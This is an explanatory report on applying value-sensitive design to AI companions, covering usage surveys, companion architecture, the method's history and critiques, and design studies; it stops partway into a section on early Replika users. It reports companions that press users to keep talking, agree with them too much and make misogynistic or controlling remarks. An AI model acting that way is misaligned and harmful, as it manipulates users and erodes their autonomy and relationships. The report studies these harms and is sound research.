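# Value-sensitive design of AI companions: building systems that support users' relationships rather than exploit them

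## What AI companions are and why their design raises questions of value

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers sell mainly for work and information. Users can grow attached to both kinds of product, and a company can use that attachment for users' benefit or at their expense. Value-sensitive design, a method for identifying the human values a technology affects and building them into its features, is hard to apply to companions.

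### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, launched in 2017, is among the best-known apps sold as companions. Its users name and personalise an avatar and choose a relationship type, such as friend or romantic partner, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), which puts the app's user base at over 30 million by August 2024. On Character.AI, users browse characters that other people have written, such as fictional heroes, mentors, therapists and lovers, or write their own. Chai and Talkie are also built around chat with such characters.

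ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not labelled as companions, but in practice their uses overlap with those of companion products. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 people. ChatGPT attracted more practical use and Replika more emotional use, but some people wrote documents with Replika and some treated ChatGPT as a confidant. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a Stanford report that grew out of a workshop with researchers, companies and civil society groups, concludes that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly finds no meaningful distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people use for companionship.

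People often begin using a chatbot as a companion without meaning to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. The chatbot replies sympathetically, the worker says more, and on the next bad day the worker turns to the chatbot first. The makers of general assistants say that companion-like use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), and Shi and colleagues cite company reports in which about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. But those interactions could involve more than 3% of users. Someone who asks forty questions about work and one about a divorce adds very little to that share, but may still have relied on the chatbot at an important moment.

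### How many people use them, and for what

Published estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to about 80%, mostly because pollsters counted different things and surveyed different groups.

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives estimates at the low end. In its February 2026 survey of US adults, 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from a chatbot. The survey sampled 5,119 people, according to the Social Science Research Council, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these numbers and the next.

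Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of US adults who use the internet as users of AI companions. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 of these adults in May 2026 and counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was one of the seven, and 66% of those counted had used a chatbot for it. Smaller shares had asked for advice on personal matters (38%), discussed their feelings (32%), turned to a chatbot when lonely (20%) or used one for romantic chat (9%).

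The two surveys give similar figures for companionship and emotional support. Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. Thirty-eight per cent of 27% is about 10%, the same as Pew's figure for emotional support or advice. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in wording and in the period they cover, but it suggests that the headline figures differ mostly because only one counts use for amusement.

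In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not show where the intimate conversations took place. Still, given these figures, rules or design standards for dedicated companion apps alone are unlikely to reach most companion users.

Figures for young people are higher. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had ever used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to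 24 had interacted with one, and that about half of those who had were regular users.

Trying a companion is much more common than growing attached to one. In a US and UK survey that Axios described, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 reported some experience using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. In the Elon data, 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend. They make up about 8% of all adult internet users, which is still a great many people.

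### Why people's own accounts mislead

All of these figures are self-reported, and there is good evidence that people's answers vary with the question asked. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI and examined the same behaviour in three ways.

The researchers first asked participants, "What is your primary use for character chatbots?" (the wording is in the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, 2026). Participants had to pick one answer from productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, and curiosity. Only 11.8% picked social or relational use. The researchers then asked people to describe, in their own words, their relationship with the chatbot they used most, and 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or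 "romantic partner". Even among those who had given another main use, 46.8% described the chatbot this way.

A subset of 237 participants also donated logs of 4,664 chat sessions, which the researchers summarised and sorted using language models. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0%.

A person can open Character.AI mainly for fun and also have a character there whom they call a friend, but a question that allows one answer will record only the fun. The gap therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of denial. In their follow-up a year later, Zhang and colleagues replaced the single choice with a separate rating for each use, because participants' answers had shown that the uses often occur together. The logs are also imperfect evidence, because people who share their chats may not be typical and, as the researchers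 note, a love scene with a fictional vampire may be only storytelling.

Embarrassment probably plays some part too. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* reports that many young people who worked with a research team rejected the phrase "AI companion", which carried a stigma, and responded far better to "AI character". Other people began with a routine task and drifted into emotional conversation, so a stated motive seems a poor guide to who is using a companion. Protections that switch on only when users say they came for companionship would miss nearly half of the remaining Character.AI users, who gave another reason and then described a relationship.

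### How a companion is built

An AI companion is built on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model can write in almost any voice, so the product needs a persona to fix one, usually a written description that the software places before the conversation. On Character.AI, a character's creator specifies its name, its personality and some guidelines for its behaviour, and the model bases its replies on that description. The product may also add an avatar and a synthetic voice.

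A companion's memory comes from the software around the model, which saves earlier messages, or short notes drawn from them, and inserts the relevant ones into later conversations. The model itself retains nothing between conversations. If a user mentions a job interview on Tuesday, the software can add a note about it to Thursday's conversation, so the companion can ask how the interview went.

Many companions also send messages unprompted. A timer, or a rule such as "no activity since yesterday", triggers the model to write a message, which appears as a notification on the user's phone, much like a text from a friend. This is a small technical addition, but it lets the company, as well as the user, decide when a conversation begins.

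Companies earn money from AI companions through subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, collects examples of how they sell them. Replika's website introduces "The AI companion who cares", and xAI offers a companion mode with animated characters to people who pay for its Grok chatbot. Income does not follow use exactly, since a subscriber who seldom opens the app pays the same as a heavy user. But people tend to cancel subscriptions they have stopped using, and advertising brings in more the longer users stay on the app. Shi and colleagues argue that companies therefore have strong incentives to optimise for time spent, number of messages and return visits. Dora Zhao, who worked on the Character.AI survey, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026),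 "These AI companions are designed to promote engagement." Both judgements come from outside the companies and do not rest on their internal records.

### The same features comfort people and hold them

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. They define AI companionship as sustained and emotionally significant interaction, a narrower definition than most of the polls use. They recruited through Reddit forums on the subject, so their interviewees were more committed than the average user. The interviewees valued the companions' availability, memory, personalisation and responsiveness, and experienced these technical properties as qualities of a relationship. One described waking at night unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, when there was no friend or therapist to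 call. Another, who was recently divorced and dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work, missed talking to someone who knew them.

Benefits like these are hard to dismiss and hard to separate from the risk. A friend gets tired, disagrees, has troubles of their own and eventually goes to bed. An AI companion does none of this unless it is designed to, so even a helpful late-night conversation has no natural end. The memory that lets a user feel known also makes leaving harder, because a new app starts from nothing. A persona that expresses affection can make closing the app feel unkind. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking. Only 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss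 it a lot.

The central problem in designing companions is that what makes one comforting also gives it the power to keep people using it against their own interests. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how causes in the product, including training toward the wrong objective, could lead to harms such as reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships. The paper presents these links as hypotheses for others to test. Linthicum similarly treats companionship as a dual-use technology whose net effect remains an open question.

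Attachment alone does not show that a companion is harming its user, since people are also attached to their friends, and few would call that a defect of friendship. Not everyone becomes more involved over time, either. Eom and Renner's interviewees described periods of heavier use, steady use and pulling away. To judge when a companion is harming someone, it helps to distinguish engagement, flourishing and emotional reliance. Engagement is how much a person uses the product, measured in minutes, messages or days active. Flourishing is that person's life going well over time, in relationships, purpose and autonomy as well as in mood. Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or crowds out other support.

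Suppose two people each talk to an AI companion for two hours every evening. One is grieving and, with some encouragement from the companion, has started to phone an old friend again. The other has stopped answering friends' calls. A company that tracks only engagement will count both as successes. Researchers also have trouble telling such cases apart. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being in the Character.AI survey. Young companion users in Gallup's survey were lonelier than others, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led people to AI or AI use made them lonelier.

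Value-sensitive design gives a company a goal other than engagement. Designers identify the values at stake for people who use a companion and for the partners, parents and friends who don't use it, then turn those values into requirements specific enough to test. For the second person in the example, one requirement might cover how the companion responds when a user mentions an unanswered call.

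## How value-sensitive design works

Value-sensitive design began with Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's 1992 analysis of human agency and responsibility in the design of computer systems. Friedman named the method in the mid-1990s. In 1999 both joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) gives the fullest account of the method, setting out 17 techniques and drawing on two decades of projects, from web browsers to wastewater plants.

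In the 1990s most designers thought about "users" and asked whether a system was reliable, efficient and easy to use. A system can be all of these and still be objectionable. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a program that looks for benefit fraud by asking unemployed people many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. Applicants might find it easy to use and still resent the intrusion.

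Friedman and colleagues defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, from morning tea to justice. Friedman and Hendry keep this broad definition but add a focus on ethics and morality. In their view, a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but do not determine which are realised, because people use the same product in different ways. Designers therefore have to study people as well as features.

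### Three kinds of investigation

The method combines conceptual, technical and empirical investigations. Friedman's group first used all three together in a project on cookies, the small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later. Cookies can come from the site being visited or from other companies, often advertisers, in which case they are called third-party cookies. Friedman and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission report from 2000, which found that 59% of websites collecting identifying information neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for their consent.

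In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The definitions should be precise enough to judge a product against. For cookies, the central value was informed consent. The team drew on the Belmont Report, the 1978 US guidelines on research with human subjects, to break consent down into five conditions. Disclosure means giving people accurate information about the likely benefits and harms, and comprehension means that they understand it. Voluntariness means that they are not coerced. Competence means that they have the mental, emotional and physical capacities the decision requires. Agreement means that they have a clear chance to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

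Technical investigations concern the technology itself. Designers may examine existing products or build new ones, and the cookie team did both. It first checked the versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer released between 1995 and 1999 against the five conditions. The browser makers had added several cookie controls, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie without notice by default, just as they had in 1995. The information they displayed didn't include how a particular cookie might help or harm the user, and Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to refuse them one at a time.

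The team then built new controls for Mozilla, an open-source browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could ignore the entry or click it to manage that cookie.

Empirical investigations examine what people value, how they rank competing values, and whether they act as they say they do. Researchers can use interviews, surveys, experiments or records of behaviour. The cookie team tested its controls on users during development. The results were mostly positive, but they exposed a gap in the definition of consent. People who must answer a question about every cookie soon stop reading and accept or refuse automatically, so their consent is no longer informed. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction.

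The tests also showed that users wanted to know when a site stored a cookie, and when and why it tried to use one. The team then returned to the technology and found that HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and websites exchange data, limited how much of this information a browser could provide.

Researchers disagree about how far the method runs in one direction. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe a "top-down" process that starts from intended ethical effects and ends in technical specifications. The cookie project roughly followed this order, at least at first. In response to similar descriptions, Friedman and Hendry say that a project may start with any of the three investigations. Their group's work with homeless young people began with empirical research, and its work on security for mobile devices began with the technology.

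### Stakeholders and value tensions

Direct stakeholders use a system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders in a medical records system. Patients are usually indirect stakeholders, although the records are about them. These are roles, so one person can hold both. A police officer whose patrol car has a camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, and an indirect one if a colleague's camera films her on an evening walk.

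In a stakeholder analysis, designers list these roles, record what each group could gain or lose, and explain why they included some groups and left out others. The cookie project focused on people using the browser, so another project better shows what indirect stakeholders can add. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside, and studied whether the view benefited the person working there. They soon saw that people crossing the plaza were appearing on the screen without knowing it. The team surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30.

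More women than men in the survey were concerned about their privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. Men in the plaza were also more concerned than men who had sat in the office with the screen, but women's answers did not differ this way. It seems that some people judge a camera differently depending on whether they are watching or being watched, so a designer who consults only the buyers of such a product will underestimate the objections.

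A value tension arises when serving one value, or one person's value, makes another harder to serve. In the cookie project, telling people more meant interrupting them more. Friedman and Hendry prefer "tension" to "trade-off" because designers who expect a trade-off tend to stop looking for a solution that preserves both values. The project's sidebar preserved both by informing people without interrupting them.

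Many tensions can't be resolved so easily. Friedman and Hendry suggest looking for features that people can accept for different reasons. One household may want to run its dishwasher at off-peak hours to save money and another to save energy, and the same control will suit both. If no design seems acceptable, they advise designers to consider pausing, which is sensible but will be hard for a company with a launch date.

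### Scenarios, dams and flows

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Design scenarios usually follow one user through one task, but value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders and the effects of long-term and widespread use. In a scenario about cookies, a woman might look up divorce lawyers on the family computer, and her husband might then see advertisements for them. Designers would be unlikely to think of that case from a description of how cookies work.

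Researchers can use scenarios to find questions to study. In a project that Friedman and Hendry's book describes, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote scenarios about phones that let parents monitor teenagers, then interviewed nine teenagers and their parents. The families worried much more about a phone reporting a teenager's mood than about it reporting a location. The researchers had expected teenagers to want to share less than their parents asked for, but parents and teenagers mostly agreed, and where they disagreed, the teenager was usually willing to share more. These families had volunteered together and presumably got on fairly well, so the finding may not hold for families in conflict.

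Designers use value dams and flows to choose between options once they know what stakeholders think. They first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Suppose 120 of 200 people like a scheme for handling third-party cookies in which advertisers give users discounts in return for keeping a profile of each user. If 20 people strongly object, the designers remove the scheme, even though most people like it.

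Researchers have usually set the threshold for a dam at around 7% to 10%. Friedman and Hendry call this a rule of thumb and say there is still no settled way to choose the figure. The choice matters a good deal in small studies. Tamara Denning and colleagues, who used a variant of the technique, interviewed 13 people with implanted heart devices about eight possible security systems. One person in 13 is 7.7%, so with a 7% threshold a single patient could veto a design.

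Putting the dams first protects people whom a majority would outvote, which is the technique's main attraction. However, counting objections does not show whether the objectors have a good reason. Some people might strongly object to a privacy control because it would end a practice they profit from.

### The value hierarchy

A team that has agreed on which values matter may still not know what to build. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a three-level "value hierarchy" to make the step from values to design explicit. The top level contains values such as autonomy or privacy. The middle level contains norms, which are general instructions to do something or refrain from it. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to check.

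Each norm specifies a value, and each requirement specifies a norm. Designers adopt the requirement for the sake of the norm, and the norm for the sake of the value, so the requirement also serves the value. They never adopt a value or norm for the sake of something that serves it. A reviewer can therefore ask what any requirement is for, or what the team has done about any value.

Friedman's group did its cookie research a decade before van de Poel published his hierarchy, but the results fit it well, with informed consent as the value at the top.

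| Norm, adopted for the sake of informed consent | Requirement that specifies the norm |
|---|---|
| Disclose what sites are doing | An entry appears in the sidebar whenever a site sets a cookie |
| Help people understand it | Third-party cookies appear in red and all others in green |
| Let people accept, decline and change their minds | A click on any entry opens a tool for managing that cookie |
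| Do not distract people unduly | Entries stay at the edge of the window until the user clicks |

A specification can fail at either step. Van de Poel requires that each norm be an appropriate response to its value, that the norms together be enough to do the value justice, and that meeting a requirement count as meeting its norm. The second row of the table looks weakest. An engineer can quickly confirm that third-party cookies appear in red, but a user who has never heard of them learns little from the colour.

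Each step down the hierarchy requires judgement, because a value does not logically entail its norms or requirements. IoF2020's guide for developers, *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, gives autonomy as an example. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and possible requirements include always revealing the options available and showing the pros and cons of each. Another team could accept the same norm and write different requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018) reports that one of van de Poel's own examples is chicken husbandry. People who agree that hens need enough living space can still disagree about how many square centimetres that is, but the hierarchy at least shows them where the disagreement lies.

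### IEEE 7000 and the engineering of values

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, spent five years developing a similar process, which it published in 2021 as IEEE 7000. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in November 2022. The city of Vienna has since announced that it will use an approach based on the standard to improve its online portal for citizens.

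A team applying that approach first establishes where and how people will use the system, whom it will affect, and how much control the company has over outside partners. To identify the values at stake, the team asks what benefits and harms the system could bring to direct and indirect stakeholders (utilitarianism), how it might affect people's character (virtue ethics), and which principles it might breach (duty ethics). It also considers the ethics of the culture in which people will use the system. The team groups the answers by value, ranks the groups, and writes "ethical value requirements" for them. It then turns these into system requirements through a risk analysis, which is more detailed for high-risk systems.

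IEEE 7000's chain from value to ethical requirement to system requirement closely resembles van de Poel's hierarchy. The standard adds documentation and a role for senior managers, so an outsider with access to the records could trace a feature back to the decision behind it. It also gives moral philosophy a fixed place in the process. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) offers some support for using several theories at once, concluding that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. A team that uses only one will probably miss something. Using several does not settle which value should take priority in a conflict, so managers still have to rank them. Because IEEE 7000 standardises a process, a company could follow every step and still rank the values badly.

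### When the system learns

The cookie sidebar always did what its programmers specified. A machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from examples or feedback, so its designers choose the goal and the training without writing out each response. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, show why this makes value-sensitive design harder to apply, using the example of an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to select returns for extra scrutiny.

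The office wants the system to be free from bias. Its designers forbid the network to use ethnicity, an ordinary design requirement. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so they exclude those too. The network may still learn bias from unrepresentative data or from tax officials' past decisions, so they correct for both. Even then, the trained network may behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because it arises from learning, and opaque, because people cannot readily find it by inspecting the network. They add that a system may "disembody" its values as it adapts, so a product can meet its requirements at launch and violate them later.

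One proposal would change the method in three ways. First, designers should start from values and norms that experts have already identified for AI, such as explicability, and add whatever their own stakeholders raise. Second, they should distinguish the values a system must respect from those it should promote, since a system can avoid doing harm without doing any good. The proposal suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as the values to promote. Finally, designers should release a system in stages, monitor it throughout its life and redesign it when problems appear.

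The last change probably matters most. Friedman and Hendry already advised designers to keep evaluating a product after release where possible, but with a learning system this becomes necessary. The change also affects what counts as meeting a requirement. An engineer can verify a sidebar by reading its code and trying it out, but verifying a requirement on learned behaviour takes many trials and a judgement about how many failures are tolerable. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) adapt the method to chatbots and voice assistants in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*. They warn that it is difficult to assess whether a technology supports a given value at all, and note that the method's creators acknowledge this.

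### Criticisms and replies

In 2003 Friedman and Kahn published a list of 12 values that designers should consider, and a later version had 13, including privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability and calmness. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that researchers who start with a list are liable to find the values on it and overlook what matters to the people they are studying. Alan Borning, who had helped develop the method, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that value-sensitive design overstated how universal its values were.

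Friedman and Hendry accept that any list of values is incomplete and favours the people whose concerns it reflects, but they defend having one on practical grounds. When Friedman and Kahn wrote theirs, technology projects gave human values little attention or money, and naming some values gave designers a basis for asking for both. A list also saves each new team from defining privacy from scratch. Umbrello and van de Poel point out that asking stakeholders can miss values too, because people may not mention something important and researchers may not invite the right people.

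Using both open questions and the list seems best, provided that researchers ask the questions first and then use the list as a check. The list leaves out friendship and love, which Friedman and Kahn named among the many values they had omitted. A team designing an AI companion from the 13 listed values alone would therefore start without the two that users are most likely to bring up.

A second criticism concerns whose values count. Friedman and Hendry concede that no procedure guarantees a complete list of stakeholders, and that they have no principled way to weigh a direct stakeholder's interests against an indirect one's. They leave the final decision to designers and hold them responsible for it. As a safeguard, they recommend that a team keep separate records of the values of the project's sponsors, the designers and everyone else. Borning's group did this for UrbanSim, a program that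 simulates how cities grow. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating all sides evenly, so the group scheduled regular reviews to catch any drift towards the designers' own values. If the sponsor is a company that keeps the record private, users and their families have to trust the company's account of how it weighed their interests.

The most serious objection is that the method lacks an ethical theory. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that "what people consider important" conflates moral values with mere preferences. A survey can show what people want, but not whether they ought to have it. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren likewise argue that designers need to add an ethical theory to the method, because without one they cannot separate genuine values from preferences or justify choosing one value over another.

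Friedman and Hendry reply that philosophers have not settled these questions and that designers cannot wait for them. They leave each team to choose and defend its own ethical framework. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for instance, has combined the method with care ethics, and another researcher has used just war theory. Steven Umbrello goes further, arguing that the method already commits designers to human well-being, justice and dignity. Those commitments would exclude some designs, but well-being and dignity can conflict, as when a product makes people feel better by deceiving them.

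The cookie project tends to support Jacobs and Huldtgren. Its first five conditions for consent came from the Belmont principles, an established code of research ethics, and only the sixth came from user testing. If users had told the team that hidden cookies did not bother them, those principles would still have been a reason to disclose the cookies. Designers without such a code must argue for a moral standard of their own before they can say which of two conflicting values should take priority.

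## Applying the method to a companion

A team that builds an AI companion has to translate values into what the companion says. For example, the team may agree that users should be free to leave, but it must still decide how the companion replies when a lonely user says good night. The framework by Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot offers a procedure for this.

### From values to a draft conversation

Sadek and colleagues bring two groups into a workshop. One group is building the chatbot, and includes people such as designers, developers and managers. The other is made up of outsiders, such as future users, subject experts or members of the public. In each of the workshop's three activities, the groups work separately and then combine their results.

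In the opening activity, the builders write down on cards what the technology can do, using metaphors where jargon would be unclear. The outsiders write value scenarios about using the chatbot, with a sheet of common design choices, such as text or voice and the chatbot's personality, to keep the stories realistic. Sadek and colleagues prefer stories to direct questions because people are often unaware of their own values. Everyone then matches capabilities to scenarios and discusses those left unmatched. In a workshop on a companion, one unmatched card might read "can message the user first", a capability that no outsider wanted.

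Next, the outsiders name the values behind the matched cards, note which group each came from, and rank the values. The builders turn the same cards into requirements, listing a situation, a capability and the values involved for each. The whole group then discusses the requirements and decides which to keep, using value dams and flows.

In the last activity, both groups draft conversations as flowcharts, using a published set of 15 conversational patterns. They then act out each other's versions and discuss differences in content, tone and personality. The transcripts, flowcharts and notes make up the prototype. Developers can work directly from these, which matters because engineers tend to see workshop results that need translating as extra work.

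In the version published in 2025, Sadek and colleagues evaluated the framework with workshops, interviews and a comparative survey. They concluded that it made builders more sensitive to values and gave users more influence. According to the framework's promotional website, *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values*, users judged the prototypes 50% better aligned with the intended values than a control, and 60% better aligned with their own values. Without a sample size or a rating scale, those percentages are hard to interpret.

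The choice of control also matters, because only a collaborative control can separate the effect of the framework from the effect of collaboration. In the original plan, an independent designer would write the control alone. In a later project description by Sadek, practitioners work on a fictional case, and the control also comes from collaborative design, but without the framework.

Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their participants and the values they expressed were Eurocentric, and that the framework does not fully deal with value conflicts or differences in power between participants. They also left large language models to future work. This is a serious gap for companions, because a language model can depart from any example it is given, whereas a scripted chatbot follows its flowchart. Workshop role-play also cannot reproduce a relationship that has lasted six months.

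### A classroom case

In *Value-sensitive design of chatbots in environmental education*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the method to build five working chatbots for a high-school course on climate change. The chatbots were built on a language model and had the personas of a fisherman, a kelp researcher, a civil engineer, a social media influencer and a college student.

Their 14-member design team consisted of three high-school students, four undergraduates, two teachers and five environmental educators. It met eight times over six months, for 17 hours in all. Members invented backgrounds for the characters, chose images as metaphors for talking to them, and discussed the good and harm that AI could do. The researchers then sorted 250 excerpts from these sessions by the value each expressed. Identity came up most often (75 excerpts), followed by connectedness, meaning a bond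 in which someone feels heard and valued (56), and self-direction (44). Human well-being, environmental sustainability and trust had between 23 and 28 each.

The researchers had expected the usual AI ethics concerns, such as privacy and bias. If they had started from a standard list, they might have missed the two most frequent values. Even people designing a tool for schoolwork wanted a bond with it. One metaphor card compared the college-student chatbot to an older sibling or friend.

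The team derived design principles from the values, then turned the principles into a checklist for judging replies. For instance, a chatbot should invite students' questions to support self-direction and cite evidence to earn trust. Five trained raters answered yes or no to each item for 375 replies. They found that 44 replies, or 12%, touched on the character's identity only superficially. The team then revised the prompts, connected the chatbots to sources that included interviews with local people, and used a language model to rate both versions. The share of replies citing a source rose from 8.8% to 25.9%. Only 5.9% of the new replies invited students to reflect on well-being, so the team began rewriting the follow-up questions.

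These percentages describe the chatbots' replies, and Nguyen and colleagues left the effects on students to later work. Still, defining what counts as success, rating a sample, revising, and rating again is a workable way to check learned behaviour. A companion team could use the same procedure but would need a different checklist. For example, ending a reply with a question encourages a student to think, but it can also keep someone in a conversation they are trying to leave.

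### Whom a companion affects, and how

A companion's direct stakeholders are its users, including children who get into a product meant for adults. On a platform such as Character.AI, people who write characters for others are also direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include users' partners, parents, children and friends. They also include anyone a user talks about, such as a sister whose divorce ends up in the companion's memory, and any real person a character is based on. The team should record the company's own interests separately.

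One starting point for identifying the values is Javed's (2024) master's thesis at Delft, *Responsible Design of Future AI Technologies Fostering Social Connectivity*. Javed presented focus groups of young adults with speculative scenarios about AI assistants that help people stay in touch, and identified nine values, including privacy, transparency, authenticity, emotional connectivity, connection between humans and "personal effort". Personal effort is presumably on the list because a kind message means less if software wrote it. It also matters for companions, since an effortless friendship with an AI may make friendships with people seem like hard work.

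The map below covers six values that matter for almost any companion. The norms are examples, and another team could reasonably write different ones.

| Value | What it means for the user | Others with a stake | A possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Deciding when to use the companion and when to stop | Family members who share the user's time | Put no pressure on users to stay or return |
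| Connection with people | Keeping and forming relationships outside the app | Partners, friends, parents | Support users' contact with other people |
| Honesty | Having a true picture of what the system is | People who deal with the consequences of its advice | Make no false claims to feelings, needs or a life offline |
| Privacy | Controlling what the company keeps and uses | Anyone the user talks about | Keep only what the user has agreed to |
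| Emotional safety | Being free from humiliation and manipulation, and getting help in a crisis | Those who would care for the user | Never demean users, and respond to signs of danger |
| Intimacy | Feeling known and close | A partner who may feel displaced | Preserve shared history and let users set the terms |

Several rows conflict. A companion needs a detailed memory to make someone feel known, but that memory may include a friend's secrets. A worried husband has a real stake in his wife's evenings with a companion, but giving him access to her chats would violate her privacy and probably her trust.

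### What users do when a companion violates their values

Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied people who try to correct companions that make discriminatory remarks. They analysed 77 complaints from seven social media platforms and interviewed 20 experienced users, who also tried to correct a biased companion while thinking aloud. Misogyny appeared in 48 of the complaints and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. Some also concerned appearance, disability, race and social class.

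The interviewees used seven strategies. Some erased part of the conversation, regenerated or rewrote a reply, or gave it a low rating. Others reasoned with the companion, persuaded it gently or got angry. They also edited the character's description, or stepped out of the story with a note marked "OOC" (out of character). They generally found that erasing a remark worked only briefly and that patient argument had a longer-lasting effect. All 20 at times thought of the companion as a child who picks up bad habits and can learn better ones.

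A long, gentle conversation gives the model more gentle text to continue, but it does not retrain the model on the spot. One participant who had improved a companion this way said that the discriminatory remarks would return in a chat from a new account. Correcting a companion could also be hard on users. The same participant once argued with a companion for hours without changing its attitude and ended up exhausted. Another compared erasing part of a conversation to making a boyfriend forget months of shared memories.

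In a follow-up, *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) classified 146 complaints by the value at stake, using a standard psychological scheme of ten values. Universalism, which covers tolerance and equality, accounted for 37 complaints, conformity to social norms for 25 and power for 23. The researchers then built Minion, a browser extension with a help button that suggested four replies to the companion, ranging from a compromise to an ultimatum.

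For a week, 22 people used Minion on Character.AI and Talkie in scenarios based on the complaints. They completed 274 tasks and resolved all but 16. In ten of those, the companion's replies remained extremely biased or controlling. The other six failed because of incoherent output, blocked replies and, in one case, a participant who saw no point in staying with a cheating partner.

Xiao and colleagues warn against reading the 94% success rate as a measure of effectiveness. They assigned the conflicts and paid participants per task, and participants judged their own success, partly by whether the companion apologised. The average task took 23.5 messages, counting both sides. Participants found it tiring to repeat the same boundary, and nothing ensured that the companion would respect it the following week.

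Xiao and colleagues conclude that tools like Minion suit ordinary disagreements, such as whether to watch a horror film, if users choose to use them and find some value in working the disagreement out. They argue that users should not have to negotiate over attacks on their identity or dignity, or with a persona whose design prevents it from conceding, and that the platform should prevent the harm in those cases. They acknowledge that this moral argument goes beyond their data, but it is a strong one, because a company that relies on users to correct abuse leaves its safety work to its most patient and attached customers.

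### What early Replika users expected

Complaints about faults can also show what people value, since a bug report records something a person expected and did not get. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, applied this idea to the Replika community on Reddit. They used keywords to select 14,081 of about 158,000 posts and comments, covering March 2017 to 1 January 2021.

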